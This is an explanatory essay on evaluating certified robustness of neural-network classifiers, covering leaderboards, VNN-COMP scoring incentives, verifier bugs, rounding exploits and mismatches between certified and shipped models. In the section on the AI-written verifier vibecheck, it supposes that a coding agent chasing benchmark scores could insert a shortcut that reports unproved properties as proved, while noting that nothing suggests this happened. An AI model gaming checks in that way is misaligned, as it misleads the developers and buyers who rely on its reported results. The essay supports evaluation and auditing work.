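| Kind of guarantee | What it promises | Errors allowed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The prediction is stable for every certified input. | None, if the verifier is sound |
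| Probabilistic for each input, α = 0.001 | Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. | Up to 10 expected among 10,000 certificates |
| Marginal, α = 5% | The system approves a changed prediction for at most 5% of inputs on average. | Up to 500 expected among 10,000 inputs |

The 500 errors need not be spread evenly. If pictures of cyclists made up 5% of what a camera sees, a system could approve a wrong answer for every manipulated picture of a cyclist and still meet the marginal guarantee. That would be unacceptable in a vehicle, though it may be acceptable in a photo library, where the average error rate is a reasonable measure of the harm from mistakes.

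### What a fair report would publish

A fair report would give the delivered model's certified accuracy, overall and by class, at several radii agreed in advance, including zero. The result at zero shows how much ordinary accuracy the vendor gave up. The report could also include the average certified radius (ACR), but the buyer should not use it to rank bids.

For deterministic certificates, the report would list separately the images proved robust, those with a known adversarial example, those misclassified without an attack and those undecided at the time limit. The standard CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 2/255 would then appear as a range from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wide network's as 60.3% to 74.6%. Because the ranges overlap, a reader would see that either network could be the more robust one.

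For smoothing, the vendor could publish the number of votes for the correct class on each test image, along with the number of noisy copies. A table for 10,000 images is a small file, and the buyer could use it to recalculate the results for a stricter α or estimate them for a smaller sampling budget. Some systems take fewer samples for easy inputs, so the table has to give the number of copies for each image, not just an average.

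The report would also name the kind of guarantee and state how many configurations the vendor trained and how many times it ran the certification. A buyer who still needs one number can fix the radius and certification settings in the tender and rank bids by certified accuracy. Bids that differ by less than half a point, or whose ranges overlap because of undecided images, should count as tied.

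## Leaderboards and verification competitions

A buyer who cannot run a fair comparison could rely on someone else's ranking. No public ranking of commercial products by certified robustness is known, but researchers have ranked their own work for years. Leaderboards collect the scores that research groups report for their own models, while in competitions the organisers run every entry on the same problems. The records of both offer evidence of how competing for rank affects proved results.

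### Scores that researchers report themselves

The survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li has a companion leaderboard that lists the highest certified accuracy papers report, with a separate table for each combination of test set, norm and radius. The maintainers print unpublished papers in grey and accept smoothing results only at a confidence of at least 99.9%. Anyone can propose an entry or a correction by editing a public file.

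Each row of the table gives the rank, the paper, its certified accuracy, the kind of guarantee (deterministic or probabilistic), the venue and sometimes a comment. There are no columns for accuracy on unaltered images, the verifier, the time limit or the training data. A group could therefore move up by giving up accuracy on unaltered images, and readers of the table would not see the loss. On CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255, the two highest entries, at 68.2% and 63.8%, are smoothed classifiers trained with additional unlabelled images. The highest deterministic entry is third, at 63.78%. At 8/255, the top entry is 41.78%, for a network trained with added artificially generated images, while the best network trained with interval bounds has 35.44%.

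The comments show larger differences. In one table for l2 changes, an entry at 69.79% carries a warning that its certificates rule out a switch only to the class with the second-highest score. It still ranks fourth, just above an entry at 69.0% with no such warning. Two other entries, at 70.7% and 70.5%, rank below one at 73.0%, although their developers tested them at a larger radius. At the table's radius, they might well rank first. The maintainers flagged all of this, but a reader who looked only at the ranks would miss it.

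A leaderboard of reported scores can also compare methods unfairly if researchers produced the scores under different conditions. Mao and colleagues studied this problem in CTBENCH, presented at the ICML conference in 2025. Earlier researchers had used different training schedules and verifiers, and had often tuned their settings poorly. Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods under the same conditions and tuned each one systematically. Almost every method beat its published score, often by as much as the improvement typically reported for a new method, and the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably.

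CROWN-IBP, a training method from 2020, shows how much tuning can raise a score without a new idea. The leaderboard lists it at 53.97% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos reached 60.94% by tuning it. On the leaderboard, it trails the best interval-based method, from a 2024 paper, by 9.8 points. The standard CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verifier competition, trained with a method from the same paper, reaches 66.04%, only 5.1 points above the tuned CROWN-IBP. The newer method is still better and keeps more ordinary accuracy, but tuning removes almost half of its apparent lead.

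Such a gap can arise without cheating. A group that proposes a method has good reason to tune it carefully, but little reason to spend weeks improving the older methods it hopes to beat. A vendor that published a comparison with its competitors would have the same incentives. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a rival's score in a vendor's table unless the rival or a neutral party did the tuning.

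### How VNN-COMP scores its entrants

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has ranked verifiers every year since 2020 and is the closest thing the field has to a neutral test laboratory. A win is not evidence of any product's robustness, but the competition matters indirectly to buyers because the verifier determines how much of a network's robustness a seller can prove.

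The organisers rent computers of roughly equal cost and run each team's tool on the same test cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for proving that a property holds or for finding a counterexample when it does not. It earns nothing if it gives no answer in time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Since 2025, tools have received no bonus for finishing faster within the time limit.

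The test cases come in groups called benchmarks. On each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. They add these scores to get the tool's total, so every benchmark counts equally. The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400.

| Tool and place | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
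|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck (2nd) | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox (12th) | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate (13th) | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Weighting benchmarks equally makes some test cases worth far more than others. If the best tool solves every case, each of the 12 cases in the benchmark on safety certificates for control systems is worth about 8.3 points, while each of the 1,080 cases in the benchmark on questions to chatbots is worth about 0.09. A team therefore gains as much from solving one more control case as from solving 90 more chatbot cases. The 65.4-point gap between first and second place is equivalent to about eight control cases.

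The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, show that finding proofs is harder than finding counterexamples. SuperSimple runs a standard PGD attack and then tries a fast incomplete proof, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote it, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to separate good verifiers from ordinary ones.

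### Who chooses the problems

Anyone may propose a benchmark, and the teams that enter tools vote on the proposals. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the organisers score the others in an extended track if they get at least one vote. In 2026 every proposal got at least one vote, and six went into the extended track, where α,β-CROWN and vibecheck again came first and second.

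The vote lets competitors help choose the benchmarks they are scored on. A team has a reason to support benchmarks that its tool can read and solve, and to leave out those that would expose a weakness. The threshold of one half prevents a single team from deciding the outcome, but it doesn't help if most tools share a weakness. No team would gain points from a realistic problem that no current verifier can handle, so over time the vote favours problems within reach of existing methods. This may be one reason the camera movements in MetaRoom are very small.

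The same people also tend to fill several roles. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, one of the two general chairs listed by VNN-COMP, belongs to the teams behind two entrants, vibecheck and nnenum, and proposed three benchmarks. Kaulen and Tobias Ladner, listed first on the 2026 report, entered tools too. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen specialists, and no one has shown that it distorted the ranking.

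By the published totals, the winner, α,β-CROWN, finished only 56 points short of the maximum. Even if it lost all 56 on the 17 benchmarks its team did not help propose, it averaged almost 97 out of 100 on them. By this rough check, its large lead over the third-ranked tool does not depend on benchmarks its team helped propose, although its narrow lead over vibecheck might.

Proposers also influence the result in less visible ways, by setting time limits and filtering cases. The team behind the verifier CORA set a short limit of about 30 seconds per case for its benchmark to encourage fast verification. For two benchmarks of photographs, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a simple version of its own method could already prove robust. This makes the remaining test harder for everyone, but it defines difficulty by what one family of techniques can't easily prove.

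Teams can prepare for much of the competition in advance. Of the 24 benchmarks, 15 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), proposers supply a program that generates new test cases from a random seed, and in 2025 teams had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final cases. But the networks often stay the same, and a team may use different settings for each benchmark. Among the entrants, NNV's team tailors its approach to each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without tuning. A customer whose network differs from the benchmarks would probably get worse results from a tuned tool than its ranking suggests. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues include less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

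### When guessing pays

A false proof is the most serious error a verifier can make, because a seller could pass it on to a buyer as a certificate. The 150-point penalty is meant to deter false proofs, but whether it does depends on how often someone notices them.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the input breaks the property, the tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If no tool produces such an input, the claimed proof counts as correct and earns 10 points. A tool can therefore gain points by guessing that a property holds, but not by guessing that it fails.

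Let q be the probability that a claimed proof is wrong, and d the probability that some other tool exposes the error. The tool loses 150 points with probability qd and earns 10 otherwise, so

expected score = 10 × (1 − qd) − 150 × qd = 10 − 160qd

Giving no answer scores zero. Guessing is therefore worthwhile whenever qd is below 1/16.

| Chance that an error is exposed (d) | Expected points for a guess that is wrong 10% of the time | Guessing pays until it is wrong |
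|---|---|---|
| 100% | −6.0 | 6.25% of the time |
| 50% | 2.0 | 12.5% of the time |
| 25% | 6.0 | 25% of the time |
| 10% | 8.4 | 62.5% of the time |
| 5% | 9.2 | always pays |

If competitors expose one error in four, a tool gains points on average by guessing as long as fewer than a quarter of its guesses are wrong. The organisers would have to raise the penalty from 150 points to 390 to stop a tool from gaining by guessing with a 10% error rate. Better detection would also work, since the existing penalty is more than enough if competitors expose every error.

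A benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, shows what happens when there is almost no chance of detecting false proofs. Its designers took CIFAR-10 images with an l∞ radius of 1/255 and removed those for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, as well as those that a simple method could prove. They kept 100 images for each of two networks. In the 2023 competition, one verifier reported proofs for 100% of the cases, a result that researchers later found to be unsound. The designers now warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers because they removed most of the cases with counterexamples.

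This fits the formula, which awards 10 points for every claimed proof, regardless of q, when d is zero. A program that printed "proved" for each image would therefore get full marks. The error would also hurt honest competitors, because the organisers measure each tool against the best. If the best sound verifier proved 120 of the 200 cases, it would normally score 100 on the benchmark, but it would score 60 if another tool claimed all 200. The case doesn't show that anyone guessed on purpose, since an ordinary bug in handling an unfamiliar type of network would have the same effect on the scores.

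Leaving some counterexamples in a benchmark helps catch false claims of proof only if the counterexamples are hard to find. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the 200 images have known adversarial examples. A program that claimed a proof for every image would gain 1,640 points on the others and lose 5,400 on these 36. But a program that first ran a standard attack, and claimed a proof only where the attack failed, would appear to get all 200 right. SoundnessBench counters this strategy with counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss.

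Another benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, half with a counterexample and half without. The 2026 competition did not use known answers for scoring, but Ladner and colleagues plan to explore doing so in a later year.

One entrant, SobolBox, comes close to this strategy. It samples inputs, then searches for the highest and lowest outputs it can reach. If none of the outputs it finds would break the property, it may report the property as proved. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because a search can miss the worst input. The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded two incorrect results, which earned it 2,040 points and lost it 300 before the adjustment for each benchmark. Its answers may nearly all be true, but they earned the same points as real proofs. SobolBox finished twelfth because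 it entered only 11 benchmarks and solved few of the cases, not because of penalties.

The scoring does not account for other differences in the strength of a guarantee. NNV and a related tool, n2v, included methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. PyRAT's developers say their tool fully accounts for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. They chose a machine without a GPU in 2025 and one with a GPU in 2026. A team that gave up some rigour for speed would lose no points unless a competitor exposed an actual error.

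The published totals also appear to have a floor of zero. Agate's 955 incorrect results would carry a penalty of 143,250 points before adjustment, yet its total is zero. The written rules do not specify whether the floor applies to each benchmark separately. If it did, a team that expected to score nothing on a benchmark could guess there without risk.

### Disputes over rounding

Organisers check a counterexample by running the network on one input. Because computers round numbers, two programs that run the same network can get slightly different outputs. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small fixed tolerance.

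Accepting counterexamples that exceed the allowed change by a small tolerance can penalise a correct verifier. Suppose a property allows changes of up to 0.1, and one tool correctly proves that no change within that limit does harm. A second tool submits a harmful input with a change of 0.1000001. Both tools are right, but about slightly different problems. If the organisers accept the counterexample, they can count the valid proof as an error. The number of errors in a results table then depends partly on the tolerance.

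The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run each submitted input in one fixed software environment, and a counterexample counts as fully correct only if the output breaks the property without any tolerance. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its 10 points, but the organisers cannot use that counterexample to penalise a competitor's proof. In such cases, two tools can give opposite answers and both get full marks. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. It protects a sound verifier from unfairly losing 150 points, but it also awards some points for answers that may be wrong.

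Decisions about scoring can change the order of the tools. Kaulen and colleagues also scored the 2025 results under an alternative scheme, which swapped fifth-placed NNV and sixth-placed nnenum in a ranking of only seven tools. NeuralSAT fell from second in 2025 to fourth in 2026, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. If the listing is accurate, the drop came entirely from new competitors, new benchmarks and new rules.

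Error counts need the same caution as ranks because the 2026 table of incorrect results combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 errors, and its developer, David Shriver, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples the tool had found. Such a bug would give users false alarms or useless examples, but even ten false proofs could do more damage because users would believe they were protected.

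### A verifier written with an AI model

The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI model. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models write and edit software, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software people make by directing an AI model instead of writing the code themselves. Vibecheck combines several established ways of bounding a network's outputs with a branch-and-bound program that runs on graphics processors, which they think may be new.

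The second-place verifier scored 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for the winner, and finished 465 points ahead of third place. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 test cases, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which was developed over a long series of research papers. The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, solved 1,378 cases and gave 58 incorrect results, though it ran without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck has no incorrect results listed. Its 1,161 counterexamples are easy to trust, because the organisers ran the networks on them. Its 1,947 proofs have weaker support, because although no competitor found a counterexample to any of them, competitors may not expose every false proof. If each false proof had an independent one-in-four chance of being exposed, a tool with ten of them would still have about a 6% chance of a clean record. On that assumption, vibecheck is unlikely to have more than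 about ten false proofs, but it could easily have a few. Vibecheck also entered every benchmark, including the ones built to catch unsound verifiers, which is further evidence in its favour.

The team's entry in the competition report refers readers to a July 2026 blog post by Bak for the development process. The entry lists the tool's techniques but does not describe any test of soundness. Such a description would be useful for any verifier, especially one whose code an AI model wrote. A coding agent that repeatedly changes a program to raise its score on public benchmarks could introduce a shortcut that reports unproved properties as proved. On benchmarks with few counterexamples, the shortcut would raise the score, and a developer who did not read the code closely might mistake this for progress. Nothing suggests that this happened with vibecheck. Human programmers can make the same mistake,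 as the unsound result of 2023 shows, but they produce new versions much more slowly.

Verifiers that are easy to build could also make certified scores more reliable. If two people can build a competitive tool in two months, an evaluator can realistically check a vendor's certificates with several independent programs. Each additional tool that searches for counterexamples raises d, the chance of exposing a false proof.

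### The benefits of running the tools

Despite these weaknesses, a competition fixes some problems with leaderboards of reported scores. The organisers give every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. They publish the results for each test case and the scripts that calculate the scores, so anyone who dislikes the weighting can try another. In 2026 they also released the evaluation platform, so teams can now rehearse the whole procedure on their own servers.

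Shared file formats have also improved the comparison. VNN-COMP states its properties in a language called VNN-LIB, whose first version had no formal grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read the files, and the programs differed slightly in what they accepted. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and ready-made software for reading it. Every benchmark in the regular track came with a version in the new language. A procurement agency that wanted comparable bids could state its threat model in the same language instead of defining "robust" in prose.

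Public failure also leads to repairs. Agate's developer has fixed the bug and extended the tests to catch similar ones. The organisers have changed their rules after disputes, tightening the check of counterexamples and dropping the reward for speed. Leaderboards have no comparable process for correcting old figures, so a poorly tuned method keeps its low score until someone retrains it.

The rewards are also small. Entrants compete mainly for reputation, although VNN-COMP's website invites sponsors to fund cash prizes. The companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing in 2026. Most teams are academics who describe their methods publicly and would be embarrassed by an unsound result. Vendors bidding for a large contract would have more to gain from guessing and less reason to disclose how their software works, so they may not behave as well as VNN-COMP's entrants.

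### Checking the proof as well as the answer

The International Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, has compared verifiers for ordinary computer programs since 2012, and it has gone further in checking results. Under its usual scoring, a verifier gains 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported bug. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof. Guessing that a program is correct therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if the guess is wrong less than 5.9% of the time, provided that the organisers catch every error. The equivalent figure for VNN-COMP is 6.25%, so the two competitions penalise false proofs almost equally severely.

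SV-COMP differs in how it detects false proofs. Its tasks come with an expected answer, so a false proof normally loses points even if no other tool finds the bug. Tools also have to provide a witness, a file that helps a separate tool, called a validator, confirm the result. For a bug, the witness describes a path through the program that leads to the error, and for a proof, it contains statements that hold at particular points in the program, from which the validator can try to reconstruct the argument. A correct answer generally earns full marks only if a validator confirms the witness. Validators can have bugs too, but a false proof would then have to get past at least two programs.

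*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) brings neural networks into this setting. It introduces 912 verification tasks, written in C and compatible with SV-COMP's format, and uses them to compare eight software verifiers. The tasks range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million, about 800 times as many, so SV-COMP's approach cannot simply replace the specialised verifiers.

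VNN-COMP's organizers could instead ask entrants for proofs that another program can check. For the two-unit network that needed case-splitting at ε = 0.2, such a proof would list the two cases and the lower bound on the margin in each (0.2 and 0.4), and a reader could confirm it by hand. For a large network, the list of cases may be enormous, and checking it also takes computing time. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, and several groups have begun working on producing them.

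Checkable proofs would be even more useful in a ranking of products than in VNN-COMP. There, a dozen rival tools examine the same networks, so if one produces a false proof, another may find a counterexample. A vendor will usually keep its network private, which prevents rivals from searching for counterexamples. An evaluator with access to the weights could still recheck the vendor's proof and find the faulty step, even if nobody ever found an input that made the product fail.

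## When the proof does not cover the running system

An evaluator who rechecks a vendor's proof must still check whether it applies to the product that customers run. The verifier may have a bug and report a proof that doesn't exist. The proof may hold in exact arithmetic but fail on a computer that rounds numbers. Or the vendor may have certified an earlier version of the network, or only one part of the product.

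### Bugs in verifiers

A failed attack can't confirm a verifier's proof, because the attack may have missed a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building networks with counterexamples in places they had chosen.

For each network, the researchers generated 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of them, they also planted a counterexample by picking a random point near the edge of the permitted ball and training the network to misclassify it by a narrow margin, while training it to resist PGD everywhere else. They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and with the combined attacks of Croce and Hein, and discarded every planted counterexample in a ball where an attack succeeded. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived, across 25 of the 26 networks. In the two networks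 they examined more closely, these points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps explain why the attacks missed them.

A verifier that reports a proof for any of the 206 cases is wrong. The other ten inputs for each network have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't pass the test by refusing every case.

| Verifier | False proofs among the 206 cases |
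|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on its settings |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on its settings |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

PyRAT and the newer Marabou could not run on the vision transformers, where the older Marabou made 19 of its 29 errors. No verifier gave a false proof on the 16 networks with only ordinary convolutional or fully connected layers, so the bugs affected less common designs.

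α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used a software library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. The library mishandled average pooling, a layer that shrinks an image by averaging blocks of pixels. It assumed that each block starts where the last one ends, and gave wrong bounds without any warning when that was not so. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to an outside optimisation program, but nobody has found the exact cause. The same 2023 version produced the unsound 100% score on vision transformers at VNN-COMP.

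An evaluator who used NeuralSAT to check a proof from α,β-CROWN could have got the same false proof twice. A second verifier is a useful check only if it computes its bounds with different code.

A bug can also inflate a whole score. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a published program that certifies networks with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input changes. If the margin is larger than this constant times the radius, no change within the radius can alter the answer. The researchers took a digit classifier with no special robustness and rescaled its weights without meaningfully changing its behaviour. The program then computed a constant that was far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Of the 10,000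 test images, the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 that the program had certified, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

An ordinary attack was enough to show that the score was wrong, so a buyer should run one on the certified inputs even when the vendor supplies a certificate for each input.

### Rounding

In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1, but a computer that uses the common 64-bit number format gets 0. The format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) it can store only every second whole number. The computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ before subtracting. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it gets 1. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, the same problem occurs at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

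Each unit in a neural network adds up many products, often hundreds or thousands. A graphics processor splits the sum among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images in a batch. Because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can change the result slightly, so the same network can give different outputs on two machines, or even in two runs on one machine. These differences are usually tiny, but most verifiers analyse the network in exact arithmetic, so their proofs don't account for them. A certificate is supposed to rule out every exception, including those caused only by rounding.

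In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration that a complete verifier can issue false certificates. They dimmed each test image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched within the certified ball for an image that the running network misclassified. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same convolution and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

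An incomplete verifier called CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed versions. The slack in its looser bounds protected it against small rounding errors. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from it by designing the network themselves.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images. They found an adversarial example for each image, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the distance between the two. A sound verifier would never certify that radius. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%) on a very small network, and a verifier based on a commercial optimisation program wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) on an ordinary one. The researchers also measured these distances with rounded arithmetic, so some of the adversarial examples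 may lie very slightly outside the certified radius.

Neither percentage estimates how much rounding inflates a published score, because both experiments tested for failures at the edge of what a verifier could certify. At a fixed radius such as 2/255, few test images are likely to have their nearest adversarial example almost exactly at that distance.

Jin and colleagues show that a vendor cannot solve the problem in general by subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model. They constructed a linear classifier that still has adversarial examples within the certified radius after they reduce it by 0.1. Their remedy is to replace each number in the calculation with an interval that is sure to contain the exact value. With this method, their attack failed on every randomly generated linear classifier they tested.

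Careful arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't guarantee that its bounds hold for the deployed system. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed system could produce. They prove that the first doesn't guarantee the second. If the deployed system adds numbers in a different order from the verifier, its result can fall outside the verifier's bounds.

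The researchers also built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine running them. Some classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one computing environment and 0.11% in another. The researchers ran four such tests on eight published verification methods, some in several configurations, and every method failed at least two. In the hardest test, none of the eight environments they tried triggered the bad behaviour, although some order of additions would trigger it.

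A malicious supplier built the networks in this scenario. Rounding is a much smaller problem when nobody has tampered with the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows this for three image classifiers certified in exact arithmetic. With normally trained weights, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search through ordinary images with 256 brightness levels found none at the radii researchers usually report for these models. He then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors. The digit classifier kept 98.33% accuracy, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the search refuted 370 certificates (7.9%) and may have missed others.

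A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones. A buyer who accepts weights from a stranger can't ignore rounding, though one who trusts the supplier probably can at ordinary radii, at least for networks like these.

### A different version or part of the product

A certificate covers one fixed function, and an ordinary software update can replace it. Consider the two-unit network from the introduction, which predicts class A at the input (0.5, 0.3) and which case-splitting certifies for any ε below 0.30. Suppose the vendor fine-tunes it, meaning that it continues training on new data, and the second unit changes from

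h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

to

h₂ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − x₂)

The network still predicts A at the original input, and its margin falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can move the input to (0.75, 0.05), where the network now scores class A at 0.80 and class B at 0.85. The old certificate at ε = 0.25 is therefore false for the new network. An accuracy test on unaltered inputs would not reveal this, because the prediction there is the same as before.

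Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, has a similar effect. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and the vendor stores each in 8 bits. Rounding changes each weight by up to about 0.002. In a unit with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, these errors could add up to as much as 2, although most of them normally cancel. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a property verified for the original network may not hold for the quantized one. Jia and Rinard warn that faster convolution methods and lower-precision hardware can also invalidate a guarantee, even one that accounts for rounding on the original system.

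Quantization can make verification more reliable if the vendor verifies the quantized network itself. Jia and Rinard point out that sufficiently coarse quantization can round away the differences between machines, so the verifier and the product compute exactly the same thing. They add that researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

Preprocessing changes the input before the certified network receives it. Suppose a camera takes a photograph with brightness values between 100 and 150, and the product stretches them to the full range from 0 to 255. This multiplies every difference in brightness by 5.1. An attacker who changes the original photograph by 1/255 changes the network's input by about 5/255, so a certificate at 2/255 on that input doesn't cover the change. The attacker might also change how the product stretches the whole picture by altering its darkest or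 brightest pixel. To certify the product against changes to the original photograph, the vendor would have to include the stretching step in the proof.

Many products contain several networks. In a system that reads road signs, one network may find the sign and crop the picture, and another may classify the crop. Suppose the classifier has a certified accuracy of 63% on correctly cropped signs. If an attacker can make the first network miss the sign, the classifier never runs. If the attacker can shift the crop by a few pixels, nearly every value in the classifier's input may change by more than the certified radius. Without a proof for the first network, the whole product's certified accuracy is zero, even if it works well in practice.

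Suppose the vendor also proves that the first network finds and crops 80% of signs correctly under attack. The two proofs may fail on different signs, so the combined guarantee could be as low as 43%. It could be as high as 63% if every sign with a certified classification is also among the 80%. To find the actual figure, the vendor has to count the signs for which both proofs succeed and check that the classifier's proof covers every crop the first network could produce under attack.

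### What the seller gains from an error

A vendor notices when a bug makes its verifier wrongly refuse to certify inputs, because the vendor's score drops. It has much less reason to investigate a bug that raises the score by wrongly certifying inputs, so even an honest vendor may fix the first kind of bug and never find the second.

Choosing among verifiers makes this worse. Suppose a vendor runs six verifiers on its network and publishes the highest score. If each verifier has an independent 5% chance of a bug that badly inflates the result, the chance that at least one has such a bug is about 26%. When one does, the vendor will usually publish the inflated score, and may believe it has picked the strongest verifier. A buyer can prevent this by naming the verifier and its version in the tender.

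The gain from certifying one version and delivering another can be larger, because certified training lowers ordinary accuracy (by about 12 points in the CIFAR-10 comparison in the introduction). A vendor that certified a network trained this way but shipped one with standard training could advertise the robustness of the first and the accuracy of the second. With randomized smoothing, it could certify the majority vote over many noisy copies of each image, then save money by running the network only once per image in the product. Either practice would resemble the defeat devices that made cars pollute less during emissions tests than on the road.

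No vendor is known to have advertised one network's certified score and shipped a different network, but no public audit is known to have compared the two. Some of these mismatches would happen without dishonesty. A research team may certify a model in March, and an engineering team may compress it in May to fit a cheaper chip, while the brochure still lists the March score.

Exploiting rounding errors is less useful to a vendor who only wants a better score than to one who wants to hide a weakness. In Murray's experiment, the altered digit classifier had slightly fewer certificates than the original, but the alteration let its builder hide a weakness from the verifier. Jia and Rinard describe a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. Such a buyer has to worry about sabotage as well as exaggerated scores.

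### Certificates that account for rounding

Murray offers a certificate that remains valid for the rounded calculation. The usual Lipschitz test certifies an input if

margin > L × ε

where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius. Murray's test requires

margin > L × ε + D

where D is an upper limit on how much rounding can change the comparison anywhere in the ball. Suppose the margin is 0.60, L is 1.5 and ε is 0.3, so that L × ε is 0.45. The input gets a certificate if D is 0.01 but not if D is 0.20. For a network that someone has altered to enlarge its rounding errors, D becomes large and the test fails. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted.

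The stricter test also rejects inputs that are probably robust. A vendor can recover some of them before release by running the network at higher precision and measuring the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. The table gives the certified accuracy of six networks running in the 32-bit format.

| Test set | l2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements before release |
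|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1, in standardised units | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

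A ranking could put a careful vendor at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, a vendor that allowed for rounding would report 16.96%, while a competitor with the same network would report 35.95% by ignoring rounding. A tender therefore has to impose the same rule for handling rounding on every bidder.

The loss also depends on the number format. The networks lose nothing in the 64-bit format, but Murray's method certifies no inputs in the 16-bit format. Vendors often prefer short formats because they are faster. The method also assumes standard rounding rules and does not cover hardware that merges several operations into one or uses its own shortcuts.

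### Certifiers with verified code

Developers can also prove that the certifying program is correct. Tobler and colleagues wrote theirs in Dafny, a language whose tools check that a program meets a mathematical specification. Their certifier rules out the bugs they found in the earlier program. When the earlier program works properly, the two give almost the same results, with the new certifier's certified accuracy 0.01 points lower on MNIST and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10.

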